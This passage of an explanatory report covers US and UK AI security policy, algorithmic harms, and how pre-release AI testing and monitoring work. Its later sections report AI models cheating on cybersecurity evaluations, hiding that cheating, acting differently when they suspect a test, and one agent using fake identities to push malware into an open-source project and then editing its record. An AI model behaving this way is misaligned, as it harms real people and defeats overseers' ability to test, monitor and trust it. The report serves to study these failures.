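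The promise to hospitals, banks and utilities is weaker, because CISA only has to "facilitate access" to tools. The AI tools it announced in June were for government partners to use on federal civilian networks, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA to Issue Binding AI Security Directive This Week*. Access alone may not help a small hospital much. If a frontier model finds 300 flaws in a week, a hospital with one IT employee still has just that person to deal with them, and only the manufacturers can fix the flaws in its scanners and infusion pumps.

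CISA also has fewer staff to provide help. It has lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, and the president's next budget proposed cutting up to 766 more jobs, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Its acting director has told staff it plans to hire more than 300 people for critical roles. ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’* reports that five Democrats in Congress have asked GAO, Congress's audit agency, to find out which programmes the cuts have affected.

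### How a software flaw gets from discovery to patch

Someone who finds a serious flaw usually tells the software's developer privately, so that a fix is ready before attackers learn the details. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* divides the work into five steps:

1. **Collection.** CISA receives a report, makes a first check and looks for duplicates.
2. **Analysis.** CISA and the software's vendor work out what an attacker could do with the flaw.
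3. **Repair.** The vendor develops a patch or another protection.
4. **Installation.** Where possible, users get time to test and install the patch before the details become public.
5. **Disclosure.** CISA, the vendor and the person who found the flaw publish together.

If a vendor doesn't respond, CISA may disclose a vulnerability after 45 days, even without a patch. This pressures slow vendors and lets users take precautions, but it also alerts attackers to the flaw.

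In October 2026, the process broke down for PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The details leaked onto an internet forum a day early, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* dates the first recorded attempt to exploit the flaws to 17 October, the patch to 21 October and CISA's warning that attackers were using them to 26 October. One group combined PHP2Shell with another flaw to take over 24 firewalls, two of which belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Confirmed break-ins were still much rarer than attempts, because attackers had to adapt the method to each target. In Hacktron's tests, frontier models adapted it in hours, while the open models failed.

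A patch can help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find what changed. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that in November Google described at least one hacking operation in which AI builds working attacks from new patches without human help. An agency that installs every urgent patch within three days is fast by past standards but may still be too slow to stop an attacker who needs only a few hours.

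### Gold Eagle and its missing results

The administration announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline for forming it. Anyone can report a flaw through an existing platform that the government runs with Carnegie Mellon University, as Cybersecurity Dive explains. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, Gold Eagle's software helps check reports and remove duplicates, and qualifying reports enter CISA's usual process.

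Duplicate reports are a problem for open-source software, which critical systems rely on and volunteers often maintain. If ten companies use similar models to check the same program, its only volunteer may receive ten reports of the same flaw. A clearinghouse can merge the reports and direct nine of the companies to programs that nobody has checked. Industry already had similar schemes, including one from the Linux Foundation, so Gold Eagle may duplicate some of their work, though CISA presents it as a supplement to them.

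Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but doesn't order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Companies may hesitate to report a flaw they haven't fixed. When Gold Eagle launched, the law that shields them from liability for sharing such information was due to expire at the end of September. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, wants clearer protection for companies that report themselves (GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*).

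Companies might also worry that the government will keep a reported flaw secret and use it for spying. The National Security Agency advised on the clearinghouse, and US agencies have a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. Under CISA's disclosure policy, the reports it collects are exempt from that process, which should reassure companies if the exemption also covers everything sent through Gold Eagle.

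The White House (2026) said in its launch statement that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and prioritise flaws, but gave no figures. On 28 October, CISA's Jay Gazlay said it was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, but that is a forecast of its workload. To judge whether Gold Eagle protects anyone, the public would need to know how many dangerous flaws now have a patch and how many affected computers have installed it. The administration does not seem to have published either number. A count of reports would be a poor substitute, because Gazlay also said that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored".

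There is better evidence that AI can find flaws worth fixing. A security researcher at the British firm ControlPlane used Claude models to search 349 published codebases from 33 British public bodies and found leaked credentials or other weaknesses in two-thirds of them, according to ITPro's *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases*. The Planning Inspectorate had left a working login credential public for 18 months. It says it fixed the problem within 20 minutes of the report and found no data breach. The researcher called the flaws simple and avoidable, so the public bodies could presumably have found many of them first with the same tools.

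### Attacks are rising too

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. On 5 December, Newsweek reported an FBI warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

These warnings suggest that money should go to basic security. The British centre found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and said that good security practice would stop nearly all of them. Gazlay likewise said that attackers were still getting into critical infrastructure with familiar tools. A rural hospital would probably gain more from stronger logins and someone to install patches than from access to a frontier model. The warnings don't prove that the American programme has failed, because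 nobody knows how many attacks would have succeeded without it.

### Benefit checks and facial recognition in Britain

Error rates are also available for other protective uses of AI. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used an algorithm to pick out housing benefit claims that were likely to be wrong, through fraud or mistakes, for local councils to review. In a pilot, 64% of the claims it rated high-risk were wrong. In national use, the rate was between 34% and 37% in each of three years, according to data that the privacy group Big Brother Watch obtained in 2024. About two-thirds of the people it flagged, more than 200,000, were therefore receiving the right amount.

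The algorithm may still be useful, since checking claims at random might have found even fewer errors. Whether it is acceptable depends on how reviews affect people who did nothing wrong. Sending in a few payslips is a nuisance, but a family that loses its rent money during a review could lose its home.

The Metropolitan Police report far fewer mistakes with live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. In the year to September 2025, the force scanned more than three million faces, made 962 arrests after alerts and recorded ten false alerts. The error rate per face scanned, about 0.0003%, is so low because nearly everyone who passes a camera is not on the list. About one in 200 of the roughly 2,000 alerts was false, which is a more useful figure for someone an officer has just stopped. Eight of the ten people wrongly identified were Black, which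 is worrying, although ten cases are too few to measure bias reliably. The figures also don't show how many wanted people the cameras missed, or how many of those arrested the police would have found anyway.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A self-learning model used by the Dutch tax authority did serious damage. From 2013, the authority used it to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being wrong. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. Officials examined the high-scoring applications by hand, but they weren't told why the model had selected a family, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

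The authority often treated small mistakes, such as a missing signature, as grounds for reclaiming a whole year's benefit or more. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and many fell deep into debt. The model was only one cause. Parliament had passed a very strict law, officials enforced it harshly, and the courts upheld their decisions for years. But the model helped determine which families faced this treatment, and the officials who reviewed its selections did not protect them.

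The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The government promised recognised victims at least €30,000 each, though many waited years for their cases to be settled. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. In December 2022 the government opened a public register of the algorithms that public bodies use, and in 2023 the data protection authority began coordinating their supervision. A register would have helped parents learn that the model existed, but stopping the wrong decisions would have required an official with the power and information to overrule it.

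### The American rules for agencies' own use

The US government has tried to prevent such harm with rules for its own agencies. In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-24-10, partly under President Biden's AI order. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum practices to AI that affected people's safety or rights, or stop using it. The Trump administration replaced the memo with M-25-21 in April 2025 but kept the basic method.

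| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" | "High-impact" |
| Before use | Realistic testing and an impact assessment | Pre-deployment testing and an impact assessment |
| During use | Monitoring, trained staff and human oversight | Monitoring, trained staff and human oversight |
| For people affected | Notice of harmful decisions, human review, and sometimes a way to opt out | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate |
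| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Suppose an agency wants software to decide whose disability payments to stop. It must first test the software under realistic conditions and write down the likely harms, including to privacy and civil rights. Once the software is in use, trained staff must be able to step in, and a claimant who loses money should be able to have a person review the case. The most important duty dropped from the newer memo is notifying people of harmful decisions, because a claimant who doesn't know AI was involved may not know what to challenge.

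An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably hinder critical work. The agency must report the waiver to the budget office and publish a summary. This flexibility is reasonable because an emergency service may not have time for a full assessment, but the official who grants the waiver works for the agency that wants it. Neither memo covers national security systems, so many military and intelligence uses fall outside these rules.

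### What inventories and auditors show

A 2022 law also requires agencies to publish yearly inventories of how they use AI, so the requirement stayed in place after the change of president. The combined inventory for 2024 listed more than 2,100 uses, and agencies classed 351 of them as affecting safety or rights. More than 200 uses had extensions of up to a year, so many of the systems affecting safety or rights did not fully comply by the first deadline. M-25-21 then moved the deadline to April 2026.

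GAO's checks before that deadline give reason for caution about agencies' reports. In December 2023, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it examined. In early 2024, it reviewed the two uses of AI for cybersecurity that the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, had listed, and officials told GAO that one of them was not AI.

That mistake was harmless, but it would not be harmless for an agency to leave a risky system off its inventory or wrongly decide that the system isn't high-impact. The minimum practices may then never be applied to the system, and the public may never learn that it exists. Even an accurate entry shows only that an agency says it did an impact assessment. To judge the quality of that assessment, an auditor has to read it, look at the test results and trace some of the decisions to the people they affected.

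## How promises are assessed and what pre-release tests can show

Auditors such as GAO examine one government at a time. Researchers who compare countries must first choose what to count, such as laws passed, tests run or harms avoided, and that choice largely determines which countries do well.

### A comparison of 24 countries

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* compares how well prepared 24 countries are for the risks of frontier AI outside military use. A committee of the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, published it in November 2026. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge.

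The writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference. Contributors include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, as well as foreign groups such as SaferAI. China is one of the 24 countries assessed, so some contributors helped assess their own regulator. The authors publish no overall scores and warn readers not to treat the results as a ranking.

The researchers divided preparedness into six dimensions, 22 indicators and 130 yes-or-no questions. The questions included whether a legal duty for general-purpose models was in force and whether a regulator had penalised a specific AI product. The researchers assessed laws and institutions as they stood on 31 August 2026 and counted official actions taken after the start of 2024. A "no" means only that they found no evidence in the sources they searched, so a secretive government may look less prepared than it is.

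For each indicator, the researchers place a country in one of five tiers, from S (the highest) to D. They assign the highest tier whose conditions the country meets, rather than adding up points. They describe countries in tier S or A as having "relatively stable arrangements". The table gives the conditions for three indicators directly related to the promises in the earlier sections.

| Tier | Testing and red-teaming | Control over deployment | Incident reporting |
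|---|---|---|---|
| S | Published red-team results, published tests of whole systems or agents, and an arrangement for assessment before deployment | Approval or filing, required safeguards, published access controls, a way to suspend a system, and an actual suspension or restriction | Everything in tier A, a way to share reports, and either coverage of near misses or official responses to publicly recorded incidents |
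| A | Published red-team results and system tests; or an assessment arrangement, system tests and official guidance | A way to suspend a system and an actual suspension or restriction, plus either approval or filing, or required safeguards with published test records | A reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and a specific incident that officials handled |
| B | Published red-team results; or an assessment arrangement with system tests or guidance | Approval, filing or required safeguards, plus one sign of practice | A channel, a duty or a way to share reports; or both official handling of and responses to incidents |
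| C | An assessment arrangement, system tests or guidance | Any one basic control | Official handling of, or response to, a specific incident |

Of the 24 countries, 16 reached one of the top two tiers (S or A) for setting standards, but only six did for incident reporting and five for control over deployment. Fewer than 40% did for testing and red-teaming. Across all the indicators on institutions and organisation, 51% of assessments were in the top two tiers, compared with 34% for technical safety and evaluation. Governments seem to find it easier to set up a body or write a standard than to examine a model or stop its release.

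The rule for testing can rank a country with no pre-release testing law above a country that has one. Suppose one country's law forbids release before an official safety assessment, but its officials publish no results or guidance. A second country has no such law, but a developer there publishes red-team results for its models and tests of its agents. The rule puts the first country in tier C for testing and the second in tier A. This is defensible if the aim is to find out where people know how to test a model, but it is nearly backwards if the aim is to measure whether a government has promised its citizens a test before release.

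The rule for deployment is stricter, because a country must have actually suspended or restricted a system to reach tier A. This prevents a government from getting full credit for a power it never uses, but a country where no system needed suspending can't get above tier B. China's filing system appears to meet the conditions for tier A, since a service needs a filing number to launch and officials have acted against thousands of products. But the tiers record only that China has a checkpoint, not that the standard tests there are mainly for prohibited content and don't cover hacking ability.

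Two other choices affect the results. State and provincial rules can count, so the United States can get credit for California's duty to report incidents, although the Trump administration has spent more than a year trying to override state AI laws. Laws that don't mention AI mostly don't count. This penalises countries such as Japan and India, which rely heavily on general laws, even where those laws protect people well.

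### How the G7's promises are scored

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, a network of scholars, students and professionals, scores governments on how they act on their summit commitments. Its volunteers take a commitment and look for public evidence of what each government did about it in the year after the summit. A sister group at the university does the same for the G20.

Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, cover 20 of the 148 commitments that G7 leaders made in Canada in June 2025. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. The group converts the average score to a percentage:

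percentage = 50 × (average score + 1)

One commitment was to "sustain investments in AI adoption programs" for small and medium-sized businesses, including help with access to computing power. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Britain and the European Union each scored +1, while Japan and the United States scored 0. The average is +0.75, which converts to 88%. Japan's 0 is a little surprising, because its AI law is mainly meant to encourage research and use. The scores show that most governments supported such programmes, but they don't measure whether any small business gained from them.

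The percentages can overstate progress. A government that had started work on all 20 commitments and finished none would get 50%. But the scores can also reflect a change in policy. According to the G7 Research Group, the American score fell from 95% to 75% between the interim and final reports on the 2024 summit. The United States changed presidents in those months, which probably explains much of the drop.

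The larger problem for this topic is that none of the 20 commitments the group scored covers testing AI models or protecting people from them. The G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) assessed an AI commitment from the previous summit that concerned AI at work. Just over two-thirds of the leaders' 70 technology commitments in 2025 were about AI, according to Scott in *G7 France*. But Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, observe that the leaders mostly left the governance of the leading models out of their discussions. A member can therefore comply with nearly everything the G7 agreed on AI while doing nothing about the safety of frontier models.

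### Britain by three measures

Different methods can produce very different assessments of Britain. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen give it 90%, the third-highest score. It should also do well on testing under the World Internet Conference rules, because UK AISI publishes red-team results and tests of agents. But in November the House of Commons business committee found that Britain had no legal power to access a model or stop its release.

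All three can be right because one measures actions on selected summit promises, another measures evidence of technical capacity, and the third measures legal powers. The committee's finding is the most useful of the three for judging whether Britain can keep a dangerous model off the market. The World Internet Conference stopped collecting evidence on 31 August 2026, so its assessment does not cover what happened the next day, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it first.

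None of the three measures whether fewer people came to harm. The closest measure in the World Internet Conference's work is a count of media reports of AI incidents and hazards, which the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has collected since 2020. The monthly count has risen overall, but more people use AI every year and more journalists write about it, so the count could rise even if each use became safer. It also can't show how many incidents pre-release tests prevented.

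### What a clean test can prove

A test that finds a danger is strong evidence that the danger is real. If a model breaks into a realistic copy of a company network without cheating, it can probably break into similar networks. A test that finds no danger is much weaker evidence of safety, even if the testers are skilled and the model hides nothing.

Suppose a model behaves well in all of *n* independent test runs. If it actually misbehaves at a rate *p*, the probability of seeing no misbehaviour in the tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest rate that the testers can't confidently rule out:

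*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 475 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be about 0.6%. At that rate, a model that customers give a million similar tasks a day would fail about 6,000 times daily. That may be tolerable if each failure is a rude answer, but not if it is an attack on a hospital.

The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble real use, which is often doubtful. In many safety tests, testers make a single harmful request and record whether the model refuses it. In a paper of 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that such tests may not reveal how models behave in practice, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model may refuse at first but give harmful information after a user gradually changes the context over a long conversation.

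Tests can support the claim that a model is safer than the last one, but it is much harder for them to support the claim that a model is safe, which is what ministers tend to promise. According to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, UK AISI's staff needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in a later one, roughly a 40-fold improvement. But testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they examined.

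### Too little access and too few standards

Some of the weakness comes from the conditions outside testers work under. Besides time and access to the model, they need information, such as what the developer trained the model on, which tests the developer has already run and how the model's safeguards work. Without this, they may repeat the developer's work or miss the same problems. Charnock and colleagues add that limits on how many requests testers can send may leave them with too few results to draw statistical conclusions.

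The same researchers propose giving testers more access when the stakes are higher. For a minor update, testers might need only the model's answers and basic information. For a model with significantly greater abilities, they would need a partial view of its internals and substantial information. Full access would be appropriate when a model is a large step beyond its predecessors or when the decision to release it depends on the test results.

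That last condition is close to what governments have promised. If a minister says that a dangerous model will not be released, the release decision should depend on the test results, and by this standard the testers should see everything. In practice, developers often allow outside testers only to send requests to the model and read its answers.

Developers have reason to be cautious, since information could leak and supervising testers takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues think methods from other industries could reduce these risks. Examples include temporary accounts, reading rooms on company premises, and software that lets testers study a model's internal signals without being able to copy it. These burdens seem manageable for companies that already guard the same secrets against their own staff.

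Even with more access, testers would still need a standard for what counts as passing. Ziosi and colleagues write that most standards for managing AI risk, including two international ones from 2023, were written for narrower systems. They distinguish three kinds of problem: questions on which scientists don't yet agree, new practices at AI companies that conflict with established risk management, and accepted practices that companies haven't adopted. A regulator could immediately require companies to adopt the accepted practices, but it couldn't settle a scientific dispute that way.

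A World Internet Conference paper argues that testers can reach different verdicts on the same model if they use different risk categories, benchmarks and red-team tasks. If two governments test a model and disagree, the developer can quote whichever result it prefers. The paper recommends that governments start with joint tests and comparable methods, and only later consider accepting one another's results.

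### Models that cheat

Models can also distort the results. UK AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each and found that all five tried to cheat, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). They looked up answers online, bypassed network restrictions, probed the evaluation software and attacked unrelated systems. In one test that staff had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own evaluation systems.

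Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, so some alarming scores may be too high. It is also worrying in itself, because a customer wouldn't want an agent that breaks rules to finish a job. More capable models did not cheat more often, and UK AISI takes this to suggest that training matters more than raw ability.

The testers could not rely on the models to report their own cheating. When asked, the models identified their wrongdoing and called it wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. UK AISI looks for cheating with another AI model and manual review. It describes the rates it detects as lower bounds because the AI monitor may miss some cases.

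### Models that suspect a test

Tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, can show little about a model's normal behavior if it recognizes the test and acts differently. More capable models are better at spotting the signs of a test, such as made-up data or an obstacle that seems deliberate, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*.

A model that suspects a test may still behave as usual, though, or it may suspect tests just as often when dealing with real customers. To decide how far to discount the results, testers need to know how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, and in which direction.

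Anthropic has published partial data on how awareness of being tested affects Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal signals, and a judge then scored each test transcript. In 43% of the transcripts, the judge connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. The figures for three other recent Claude models were between 32% and 36%. The forum user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how these choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done. The objection is fair because the tests would overstate the model's safety if awareness made it more careful, and understate it if awareness made it more reckless.

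OpenAI compared tests with real use and found that models that often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in the tests. The tests had therefore made these models look worse than they were. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the results remained useful for comparing models.

A model that treats its environment as unreal may also do damage. In July 2026, UK AISI gave agents internet access for a hacking test. One agent, Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone warned that the code contained malware, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should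 teach us*.

To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

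This weakens an excuse developers might use, that a model misbehaved only because it thought it was in a test. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones may do great harm, while mistaking a test for reality does none.

Newer models behaved better when testers repeated the exercise, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement could come from better training or from a better ability to recognise a test. The difference matters to a government that has promised safe models, but it can't be determined from the test results alone.

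### Realistic tests and their dangers

Making tests more realistic is the obvious remedy, but it can also make them riskier, as the July incident shows. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. In several other incidents that summer, the outside evaluator Irregular had given models access by mistake. Transformer reports that in all these cases, people took at least several days to notice what the agents had done.

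UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and resumed most of its evaluations about two months after reporting the incident. By then it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and reconsidered how it designs them (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). These changes are sensible, and live monitoring should have come sooner. But tighter controls make a test less like the real world, and a capable model may detect the difference. Testers will probably have to accept some loss of realism in the most dangerous tests and gather the missing evidence in other ways.

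### Evidence from inside the company and after release

Some of that evidence could come from evaluators who work inside a developer for months. They could watch a model do ordinary work, which it should be less likely to treat as a test. Dario Amodei's proposed law would require such evaluators, and OpenAI has agreed to allow some form of them, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #197*.

In addition to running fixed tests, OpenAI tracks how its models behave in production and uses AI agents to search for situations that provoke bad behaviour. Real use covers far more situations than any test, but the company may discover a rare failure only after it has harmed someone.

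Developers increasingly rely on AI monitors to catch such failures. A monitor reviews an agent's actions, and often its written reasoning, and can stop the agent before it causes harm. This works only as long as the reasoning is honest and complete enough to be useful. In May 2026, UK AISI warned that AI systems could become harder to oversee. Since then, it has tracked the properties that monitors depend on when testing models before release. Several of these properties are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

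Tests before release and monitoring afterwards are therefore both less reliable when a model's reasoning doesn't show what it is doing. Combining them still helps, because a monitor may catch a failure too rare to appear in 475 test runs, and testers who find a dangerous ability can tell the developer what its monitors should look for. However, nobody has to run a monitor on a downloaded open-weight model, so failures that the tests missed may go undetected.
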